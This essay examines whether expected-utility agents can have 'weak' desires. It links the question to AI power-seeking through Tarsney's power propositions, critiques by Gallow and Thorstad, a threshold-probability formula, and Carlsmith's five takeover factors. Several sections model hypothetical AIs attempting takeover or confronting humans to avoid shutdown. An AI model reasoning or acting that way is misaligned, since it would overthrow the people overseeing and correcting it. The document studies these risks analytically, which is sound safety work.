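# Desirelessness and Weak Preferences in Expected-Utility Agents

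## Why the size of a utility number means nothing by itself

In decision theory, an expected-utility agent is one whose choices fit a single rule. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists apply the model to consumers and investors, philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice, and AI researchers use it to reason about what a capable machine would do. People also describe each other, and lately machines, as having strong or weak desires, but it is surprisingly hard to say what that could mean for an expected-utility agent.

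Suppose two agents face the same three outcomes. The first gives them utilities of 0, 750 and 1,000, and the second gives them 0, 0.75 and 1. Each of the second agent's utilities is a thousandth of the first's, so the two agents would accept and reject the same bets over these outcomes, whatever the odds. The smaller numbers therefore don't show that the second agent has weaker desires.

Much of the recent interest in weak desires comes from AI safety, where a leading worry is that artificial agents would seek power and disempower people in the process. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says the argument for this worry relies on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis (roughly, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful), and argues that nobody has established a version strong enough. *It's Hard to Get Robust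 Laziness*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts the worry but is sceptical that developers could just make AIs that "can't be bothered to take over the world". Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful. It proposes that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants where that requires little of them, so that it has less reason to become an adversary.

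Such proposals rest on the hope that an AI which wants little would not run risks to get power. Whether this hope is sound depends on what "wants little" means. The most literal reading, that the AI's utility numbers are small, is meaningless because of how those numbers are defined.

### Outcomes, lotteries and the axioms

An outcome is a way things could turn out, specified in every respect the agent cares about. If a traveller cares about the weather as well as the city, "Cardiff" is too coarse to be an outcome, but "Cardiff in the rain" may be specific enough. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with probability one on a single outcome. Given two lotteries, an agent may prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them.

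A ranking of outcomes alone does not justify taking averages. In the early twentieth century, ordinalist economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that a ranking is all anyone can learn from a person's choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their point with someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Scores of 100, 0 and −8 represent this ranking as well as scores of 3, 2 and 1 do. But averages of such scores are worthless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A coin flip between outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between outcomes scored 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes is unchanged, but the second coin flip now averages 5, which is more than the first.

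Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both use the agent's ranking of lotteries as well as outcomes. If those preferences satisfy a few axioms, they determine a set of numbers for which averaging makes sense. There are four main axioms.

The first is completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. This assumption is stronger than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, discusses whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

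The second is transitivity. An agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the money pump. Someone who is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will pay a little to swap C back for A. They end up with what they started with, minus the payment, and are willing to make the same trades again.

The third axiom is continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people who balk at the idea of risking death for ten dollars would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

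The last axiom, independence, concerns lotteries that share a part. If B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and leaving everything else in it alone, never makes that lottery worse. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives the standard defence, which treats the larger lottery as having two stages. With some probability the first stage leads to a common prize, and there the agent is equally well off whichever lottery it chose. So its preference ought to turn on the remaining branch, where one lottery gives A and the other gives B. (A technical assumption goes with this, that an agent cares only about the final probabilities of a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries.)

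Independence is also the axiom that people are best known for violating. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both preferences, a result that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s. People are therefore at best rough approximations to expected-utility agents, but the puzzle about weak desires concerns agents that satisfy the axioms.

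Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average utility. They also proved that this assignment is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, so the size of a utility number means nothing by itself.

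### What rescaling leaves alone

Let u be an agent's utility function. A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number a and adds the same constant b, which gives a new function u′(x) = a·u(x) + b. Write EU(L) for the average, or expected, utility of a lottery L that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. Since the probabilities sum to one,

EU′(L) = Σ pᵢ·(a·u(xᵢ) + b) = a·EU(L) + b

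EU′(L) − EU′(M) = a·(EU(L) − EU(M))

Because a is positive, the two differences in the second line always have the same sign, so u and u′ rank all lotteries the same way, including ties. Dividing all utilities by a thousand, for example, is the case where a is 1/1,000 and b is 0, and it leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. So does dividing them by a billion. If a were 0, every outcome would get the same number and the agent would be indifferent between all lotteries, but shrinking a utility function does not bring the agent any closer to that state.

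No other change to the numbers keeps the choices the same. Fishburn proves this. If one outcome is better than another, any third outcome between them is exactly as good as one particular mixture of the two, which gives the better outcome some probability λ. A second utility function that yields the same choices must therefore place the third outcome the same fraction λ of the way from the worse outcome's value to the better one's. Similar reasoning covers outcomes above or below the pair. The second function's values for the first two outcomes therefore determine all its other values, which are the old ones multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

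That fraction is the thing to hold on to. Under a positive affine transformation a single utility can become any number whatever, and the gap between two utilities can become as large or small as one likes. But take the ratio of one gap to another:

(u(x) − u(y)) / (u(z) − u(w))

In a ratio of utility differences, the constant b cancels when the utilities are subtracted, and the multiplier a cancels when the differences are divided. These ratios stay the same under every permissible rescaling, so they can carry information about the agent. An informative ratio requires at least three outcomes. With only two, every agent that prefers the first to the second has the same utility function up to rescaling, so there is no sense, based on choices alone, in which one agent prefers it more than another does.

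The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three options. A traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. To find out where Bangkok sits between the other two, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery is worth ¼·0 + ¾·1 = 3/4, so Bangkok is worth 3/4 as well. The 0 and 1 are conventions, but once we have chosen them, the traveller's indifference determines Bangkok's utility.

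The encyclopedia rescales this function to 4u + 1. The table adds a version divided by a thousand and two lotteries that the traveller might face instead of a sure trip to Bangkok.

| Utility function | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 70% Cardiff, 30% Amsterdam | Gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok ÷ gap from Amsterdam to Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3/4 |
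| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3/4 |
| u ÷ 1,000 | 0 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 3/4 |

In every row, the agent prefers the 80 per cent lottery to Bangkok and Bangkok to the 70 per cent lottery. The two agents in the opening puzzle have this same ratio, so in expected-utility theory they are the same agent under two descriptions.

For a traveller who is indifferent at a 10 per cent chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam, relative to how good Cardiff is. This traveller will give up a certain trip to Bangkok at odds the first traveller would refuse. This difference between agents is real, and it directly affects risk-taking. Suppose the middle outcome is an agent's present situation and the best outcome is what it could get with more power. The probability at which the agent is indifferent is then its threshold probability, the chance of success above which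 it would gamble.

Rescaling utilities can seem to change an agent's preferences if one forgets an outcome. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) describes an agent with a utility of 3 for vanilla ice cream and 8 for chocolate. It prefers a 50 per cent chance of chocolate to a sure vanilla, since half of 8 is 4. Add 4 to both utilities, and they become 7 and 12. Half of 12 is only 6, so the preference seems to have flipped. Commenters pointed out that the gamble has another possible result, no ice cream, whose utility also has to go up from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 8, which still beats vanilla. One commenter recommended thinking in ratios instead. Going from nothing to chocolate is about 2.67 times as good as going from nothing to vanilla, with both the old and new numbers.

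Utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and unit are conventions, and changing them preserves the ratios of intervals. For example, a Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, which is a positive affine transformation. It makes no sense to call a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as one at 10, because the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. But warming from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as much warming as going from 10 to 20 on either scale, since the increases in Fahrenheit are 36 and 18 degrees. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contrasts interval scales with ratio scales like length, where only the unit is a convention, so an arm four times as long as a pencil is four times as long in any unit. Tiny utilities don't show that an agent's preferences are weak, just as reporting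 a day's temperature in thousands of degrees makes the number smaller but not the day colder.

Physicists eventually found a natural zero for temperature, which they could not have found from the marks on a mercury thermometer alone. Perhaps desire also has a natural zero or unit, an intensity beyond anything that shows in choices. If it does, we cannot derive it from the theorem.

### Choices without feelings

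The size of a utility number means nothing by itself because the axioms concern only which lotteries an agent prefers to which others. Fishburn stresses that they involve no notion of strength of preference. The numbers come from plain better-or-worse comparisons across a very large set of lotteries. This is easy to miss, partly because of the word "utility". Nineteenth-century economists had used it for something like psychic satisfaction, so when von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the name to their own quantity, many readers supposed they had found a way to measure satisfaction. By Fishburn's account it took about a decade to clear up the confusion, and several writers have wished that the pair had picked another term.

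The agent also doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. *Decision Theory*, another reference article, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. They may never have heard of the concept. A utility function is a compact description of a pattern of preferences, and that pattern could come from a strong ambition, a habit or a few lines of code. Knowing a machine's utility function therefore doesn't tell us whether anything inside it resembles an urge.

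Choices do not always reveal preferences, either. A person who takes an apple over a banana because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax has not shown that they prefer apples. Someone who is indifferent may pick at random, and the pick will look like a preference. For such reasons, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates what an agent would choose if offered two options from how it ranks them given its present beliefs and desires, and suggests that the theorem at best derives utilities from the ranking. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise distinguish preferences from choices, and take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On this view preferences are states of mind, but a judgement that Cardiff is better than Bangkok is still only a comparison, and no number of such comparisons, even between lotteries, will show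 how much the outcomes matter to the person making them.

Two travellers like the encyclopedia's could have all the same preferences, which are all the theory represents. They would rank the three cities in the same order and be indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery at the same probability, 3/4. Yet one might see the cities as ranging from a living hell to a dream come true, while the other sees them as ranging from bad to quite bad. Someone who watched them book holidays for a lifetime could not tell which was which.

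## The gain an agent expects from power

The two travellers would take the same risks to reach Cardiff, however differently they feel about their holidays. With a machine that might seek power, the risks it would take are what other people have to worry about. We can therefore test any supposed kind of weak desire by asking whether it lowers the gain an agent expects from power, and so the risk it would run to get it. The test requires a definition of power that works for agents with any goals, and a measure of gain that doesn't depend on the units of a utility function.

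### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by what an agent could bring about, whether or not it wants to. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice point, which may include flipping a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. These lotteries make up everything the agent can bring about, and the agent has more power when their range is wider.

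Suppose a traveller values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, and can travel only by entering one of several raffles. The best raffle gives a 30 per cent chance of Amsterdam, a 40 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff, so its expected utility is 0.6. An expected-utility agent will pick the best raffle, so the situation is worth 0.6 to this traveller, however many worse raffles it contains.

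The simplest way to compare two ranges of lotteries is by inclusion. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also offers extra ones. Extra lotteries can't hurt the agent, because it can still pick its old favourite, but they may not help. For example, someone who ranks Amsterdam last gains nothing from a new raffle in which every ticket wins a trip there.

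Tarsney models an agent whose goals are unknown by drawing its utility function at random. He assumes that the draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no range of utility functions, and has zero probability of producing a constant one, since a system that ranks nothing above anything else hardly counts as an agent. His Proposition 1 is that an agent drawn this way is more likely to choose a situation with strictly more power, in the sense of inclusion, than the one with less. If the agent's favourite lottery is available in both situations, it picks between them at random. But some lotteries are available only in the more powerful situation. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, the smaller set of lotteries is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more outcomes) can therefore separate it from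 any lottery outside it. Some utility functions increase across that line towards the extra lottery, and an agent with one of these prefers that lottery to everything in the smaller set. The random draw has some chance of producing such an agent, so the situation with more power is the more likely choice overall.

Tarsney's relation of interiority is stricter than inclusion. With three outcomes, we can draw all possible lotteries as points in a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. Interiority requires a margin on every side between the region of lotteries the agent had before and the edge of the larger region it has now, whereas inclusion lets the two touch. The agent can therefore start from any of its old lotteries and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's options in this way, since they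 help with almost any goal.

Under interiority, every agent whose utility function isn't constant strictly prefers the wider set (Proposition 2). To prove this, let L be the best lottery in the old set for the agent. Because the agent's utility function isn't constant, it ranks some outcome above another. L lies inside the new set and not on its edge, so L gives both outcomes some probability, and the new set contains every lottery close enough to L. One of these is the same as L except that a little probability has moved from the worse outcome to the better one. It has higher expected utility than L, and therefore than every lottery in the old set.

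Suppose that the traveller can now shift one percentage point between any two cities. Moving it from Amsterdam to Cardiff raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.61. In general, an agent that can move a probability of ε between any two outcomes gains at least

ε · (u(best) − u(worst))

If we divide the traveller's utilities by a thousand, the gain falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, but it is still a hundredth of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Proposition 2 therefore applies to an agent however small its utilities are, unless its utility function is constant.

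### How much the propositions cover

Tarsney thinks these relations capture several things that people expect almost any agent to want, including survival and free information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one in which it does nothing more. An agent that survives could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so learning never removes a lottery from its set.

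But real choices usually involve trade-offs. Taking a new job means giving up the old one, and even gathering information takes time. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that stand in either relation. He finds weaker relations that cover more cases by allowing outcomes to be swapped before he compares the sets. But he also proves that no complete ranking of options by power would predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

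Tarsney's strongest conclusion concerns absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no expected-utility agent could do better in another situation. Anyone is unlikely to have such power, but the value of a situation changes smoothly as its set of lotteries changes, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects that such power would tempt most expected-utility agents, unless they already had very good prospects without it or seeking it required great sacrifices. Where many agents hold each other in check and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, he thinks we may be able to predict relatively little about what they will do from the general usefulness of power.

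An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could change the toppings just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

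In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that people who say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power conflate the claim that power would be useful if the AI had it with the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power, given the costs, the alternatives and the chance of failure. We can predict what the AI will do only from the second claim. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. He also doesn't think we can assume that a superintelligent AI would find the costs low. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this is already an assumption about the AI's desires.

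Gallow also warns that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful for the same reason that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but not tautologies. His definitions, unlike the one Gallow criticises, don't refer to the agent's own goals. That seems right, but both inclusion and interiority assume that the agent keeps all its old options, so the propositions concern power gained without giving anything up.

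Whether an agent ever has such a choice depends partly on what we count as part of an outcome. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower humanity, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. Gallow therefore lets the agent care about its own acts as well as their results. If an outcome includes the act that led to it, no outcome of seizing power is identical to an outcome of not seizing it, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between the two. Tarsney grants that if agents can have preferences like these, we can't be certain that any of them will pursue power. But he suspects that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it.

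When Gallow draws desires at random, he finds some tendencies, but they are weaker than the usual argument requires. One is a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If many prizes are still to come, an agent with random desires will probably wait, because its favourite is probably among them. This bias is not the same as a bias towards survival, because it can favour Russian roulette. If playing it safe ends the game, and surviving a round brings another choice between safety and roulette, then, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is biased towards pulling the trigger.

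Thorstad makes a distinction like Gallow's and adds that even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would be useful, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad's formal criticisms target a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Roughly, it shows that most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the states make it optimal to keep options open. Because shutdown is a state with no exits, most reassignments also favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has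 enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. A sophisticated agent might see that these states are all much alike and not go there just because there are many of them. But then we can't learn much about its attitude to shutdown by counting states either.

He also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by reassigning its values. If the values he places on helping an old lady across the road and on robbing her were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. This worry also applies to Proposition 1, at least if we use it to predict the behaviour of AIs whose training wasn't random. It doesn't affect Proposition 2, which holds for each agent with the values it has. But we can't draw conclusions about bank robbery from Proposition 2, because it leaves out what an agent would have to do, or risk,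 to widen its options.

### The threshold probability

Tarsney considers one case in which seeking power is risky. The agent can stay where it is or gamble on reaching a more powerful situation, with some chance of ending up with an outcome it likes less than staying put. He notes that if the more powerful situation widens the agent's options in every direction, any agent whose utility function isn't constant will gamble when the risk is small enough. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's utilities.

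Let Q be the agent's present situation, S the result of a successful attempt to gain power, and F the result of a failed one. Assume that the agent ranks S above Q and Q above F. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent prefers to gamble when

p · u(S) + (1 − p) · u(F) > u(Q)

Subtracting u(F) from both sides gives p · (u(S) − u(F)) > u(Q) − u(F). Dividing by u(S) − u(F), which is positive, gives

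p > (u(Q) − u(F)) / (u(S) − u(F))

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Like any ratio of utility differences, it stays the same however we rescale the utilities.

The table shows the threshold for four sets of utilities.

| Failure, u(F) | Present situation, u(Q) | Success, u(S) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
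| 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |

The utilities in the second row are a thousandth of those in the first, but the agent gambles at exactly the same odds. In the third row, the agent already has nearly everything that success could bring, and it won't gamble unless its chance of success is above 99 per cent.

The last row is a warning about contentment. This agent's present situation is also worth 0.99, but failure would cost it only 0.01, as much as success would bring, so it gambles whenever it has a better than even chance. We can see why by writing the condition in terms of odds:

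p / (1 − p) > (u(Q) − u(F)) / (u(S) − u(Q))

The numerator on the right is what the agent would lose if the gamble failed, and the denominator is what it would gain if the gamble succeeded. A contented agent avoids the gamble only if the loss would be large compared with the gain.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same comparison to AIs with goals their developers didn't intend. Such an AI may have little to lose by rebelling, because humans would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its goals. The paper proposes paying AIs to cooperate, which raises u(Q). Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it fails, and values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep its threshold above 50 per cent. They could offer far less to an AI that values each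 extra unit less than the last.

Proposition 2 guarantees some gain, which puts the threshold below 1, but the gain may be too small to be worth a serious risk. For example, the traveller with the raffles could go from 0.6 to 0.61. If a failed attempt meant a trip to Amsterdam, the formula would give a threshold of 0.6 / 0.61, or about 0.984, so the traveller would accept a risk of at most about 1.6 per cent.

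### Five factors in one inequality

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar account in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which asks when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. He lists five factors, all of which fit into the formula.

| Factor | What it covers | Place in the formula | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the AI values its best option that doesn't involve takeover | u(Q) | Raises the threshold |
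| Ambition | How much it values the world it would control after a takeover | Part of u(S) | Lowers the threshold |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way to success | Subtracts from u(S) | Raises the threshold |
| Success probability | How likely it thinks it is to succeed | p | Leaves the threshold alone but makes it easier to meet |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Lowers u(F) | Raises the threshold |

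These factors make Q and S more precise. Q includes any improvement the agent could make peacefully, so it may be better than the agent's current life. S is the kind of takeover actually available to the agent. In Carlsmith's example, you might be glad to be given a flourishing kingdom, but if you could seize it only by bombing it flat, you would gain a wasteland.

Inhibition works rather like a moral rule. Someone may want the money in a bank but refuse to steal it. Carlsmith doesn't assume that ambition and inhibition combine in any simple way, but subtracting one from the other illustrates the effect. If failure has a utility of 0, the present situation 0.5 and success 1, the threshold is 0.5. If the AI dislikes the necessary lies and violence by 0.3, success is worth only 0.7, and the threshold rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. If a failed attempt would involve the same acts, failure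 is worth −0.3, and the threshold rises to 0.8. Once the dislike reaches 0.5, success is no better than the present situation, so the AI would gain nothing even from a takeover that was certain to succeed.

An inhibited AI could therefore have the same ambition as an uninhibited one and still refuse gambles that the other would take. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank fits this pattern, since he might want money as much as any robber does but also care about other things.

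### When power is nearly free

Much of the early writing on AI risk barely discusses these trade-offs. Carlsmith traces this to an assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different methods. If so, three of the five factors matter little or not at all. The success probability is close to 1, so it exceeds almost any threshold. The AI hardly needs to consider what failure would be like. With so many methods available, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. The only remaining condition is that the AI prefers the world after a takeover, even slightly, to its best alternative.

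Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI. Suppose that the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made its paperclip, that a takeover would make it certain, and that after a failed attempt humans would shut it down and destroy the paperclip. The AI then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. Carlsmith points out that even a 1 per cent chance of such a failure would make the plan less appealing, and with these numbers it would rule the plan out.

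Even a risk-free takeover could require an agent to give up more than it would gain. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and to spend the next week with family. To take over the world, they would have to leave home for a month to do hacking and construction work. They would become slightly more confident about the paperclip but lose the week with their family, so they might well stay at home. Perhaps a powerful enough AI could take over without giving up anything it valued, but that assumes even more power.

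Some recent work still leaves out the possibility of failure. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that gets a fixed reward at each time step until humans shut it down. The AI can also confront humans, which carries a one-off penalty but always succeeds and permanently removes the threat of shutdown. Suppose that the reward is 1 per step, that the AI values each step 1 per cent less than the one before, and that the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. Cooperation is then worth about 50 to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus the penalty. So the AI confronts humans if the penalty is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If a failed confrontation instead meant immediate shutdown with no reward, the AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before it confronted humans, even without the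 one-off penalty.

In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith separates easy power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed, from power-seeking that has a real chance of success but could well fail. You might get away with robbing your local drug store, but whether you try still depends on how likely you are to get caught. For easy takeovers, a very weak claim about the usefulness of power is enough to cause concern. For harder ones, we need to know how much the AI would gain and how much it could lose. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if AI progress is extremely fast, the first superintelligent AI could take over easily. He also thinks that slightly weaker AIs could let us avoid this situation, for example by working on cybersecurity and monitoring.

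The main dispute in the comments on the 2024 essay was about the value of the alternatives. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that an AI could sell its labour, accumulate wealth lawfully and buy a vast number of paperclips, whereas a war for control of the world would be expensive and might end in defeat, and other AIs would have reasons to fight back. He added that even if takeover became easier, its benefits relative to compromise could shrink too. In terms of the formula, he thinks u(Q) is high and u(S) may not exceed it. Another commenter guessed that such AIs would value their peaceful alternatives at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we wouldn't manage to make them a credible offer. If failure is also worth about zero, u(Q) is barely above u(F), the threshold is close to zero, and the AI would attempt takeover even with a slim chance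 of success.

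## Strength of desire beyond what choices reveal

The threshold probability depends only on how an agent ranks lotteries. The traveller with a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok will gamble on Cardiff only if the probability of getting there is above 3/4. But when comparing the cities without considering chance, the same traveller might judge the improvement from Amsterdam to Bangkok equal to the improvement from Bangkok to Cardiff. Bangkok would then lie halfway between the other two cities, yet the traveller would still choose it over an even gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

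Preference intensity is how much more an agent wants one thing than another, if there is a fact about this beyond its choices between lotteries. If the traveller's judgement describes such a fact, utilities don't measure how much an agent wants things. An agent might then want everything weakly without any of its bets revealing it.

### Equal steps, uneven odds

Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, begin with a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The lottery is worth 750,000 francs on average, but both would take the sure money. They may not consider 1,500,000 francs three times as good as 500,000, or they may dislike risk itself. A utility function represents the choice but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

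Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022) gives four explanations of a single utility curve. The paper is mainly about welfare, but it allows readers to substitute preference intensity. In the traveller's case, Bangkok might lie halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff in intensity, with a dislike of risk accounting for the rest of its utility. It might instead lie three quarters of the way, with no dislike of risk, between those two points, with a slight dislike, or only a quarter of the way, with a very strong one. All four travellers have a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok and a threshold of 3/4.

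For decades after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem, economists argued about whether its utilities measure the intensity of desire. Many early supporters of expected utility thought they did. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais pointed out that, if so, a rational agent cares only about the average intensity a lottery offers and never about how widely the possible results are spread around that average. Allais thought that the spread obviously mattered.

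His opponents had two replies, according to Bouyssou and Vansnick. Some, such as the statistician Leonard Savage, denied that intensity existed apart from risky choice, or at least that it could be determined. Others, including Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, accepted that it might exist but saw no reason why utility should match it.

Luce and Raiffa's argument turns on a piece of algebra. Suppose an agent prefers an even lottery between w and z to an even lottery between y and x. Then

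½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x)

and therefore

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

The agent has only picked one lottery over another, and rearranging an inequality can't add information. So the second line doesn't show that the agent prefers w to x more than it prefers y to z. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) endorse this argument in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. The axioms concern attitudes to lotteries, so the utility differences that follow from them do too, unless someone adds a further axiom about intensity.

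Bouyssou and Vansnick work out what that axiom must be. Suppose that for every lottery, some sure outcome is exactly as good. Then utility and intensity agree, apart from the choice of zero and unit, if and only if the sure equivalent of every 50–50 lottery lies midway in intensity between the two prizes. A condition on 50–50 lotteries is enough because it can be applied repeatedly, first to find the midpoint between two prizes, then the quarters, the eighths and so on. These fractions come arbitrarily close to any other, so the two scales must agree everywhere.

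The expected-utility axioms don't imply this condition, since our traveller can satisfy all four axioms while violating it. Allais always maintained that if an agent had a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, it would have to coincide with intensity, and he offered several proofs. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject the conclusion of one of these proofs because their theorem shows that the midpoint condition is indispensable.

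Another defence of identifying utility with intensity of desire remains open. Dietrich attributes it to the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Broome, among others. For Harsanyi, suitably scaled utility measures how good things are for a person, and aversion to risk is a by-product of the diminishing value of extra goods. On this view, the traveller's choice to keep Bangkok shows that the two improvements weren't equal. Whether it does depends on whether the traveller's direct comparison of the improvements means anything on its own. If it does, it can conflict with the traveller's choices between gambles, and then utility and intensity differ.

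### Measuring the steps

Allais once asked people whether their preference for inheriting 400 million over 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million over 100 million. The economist Mark Machina remarked that he would respond by asking what the question meant. To answer Machina, someone who believes that preferences have intensities needs a way to measure intensity.

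One method, which Baccelli and Mongin take from a 1955 paper by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, compares exchanges. Suppes and Winet imagine a housewife with a toaster and a floor waxer, who may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she would rather make the first trade, she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster more strongly than she prefers the blender to the waxer. The method involves no lottery, so her attitude to risk can't distort the result. It does assume that the appliances don't affect each other's value, though a waffle iron may be worth less to someone who keeps the toaster. It also gives no answer when both trades are for the worse, since she would refuse them both. An experimenter could force her to pick one, or could ask about the reverse trades, which are for the better, and infer the answer from those.

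Baccelli and Mongin compare exchanges with lotteries and with the frequency of inconsistent choices, and cautiously conclude that only exchanges both involve real choices and concern differences in preference. If they are right, some of what seemed private does show in behaviour, though not in gambling.

Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, lists other measures researchers have tried: survey answers, willingness to pay, how often people choose an option, how quickly they choose it, how far they will travel for it, and neural activity. He doubts that any of these justifies precise numbers. If intensities formed a scale like temperature, there would be an exact ratio between the strength of someone's preference for one school over another and the strength of their preference for a third over a fourth, and he finds that unrealistic. His own model only ranks intensities.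 For example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, it requires your preference for A over C to be at least as strong as either of the other two, but not to equal their sum.

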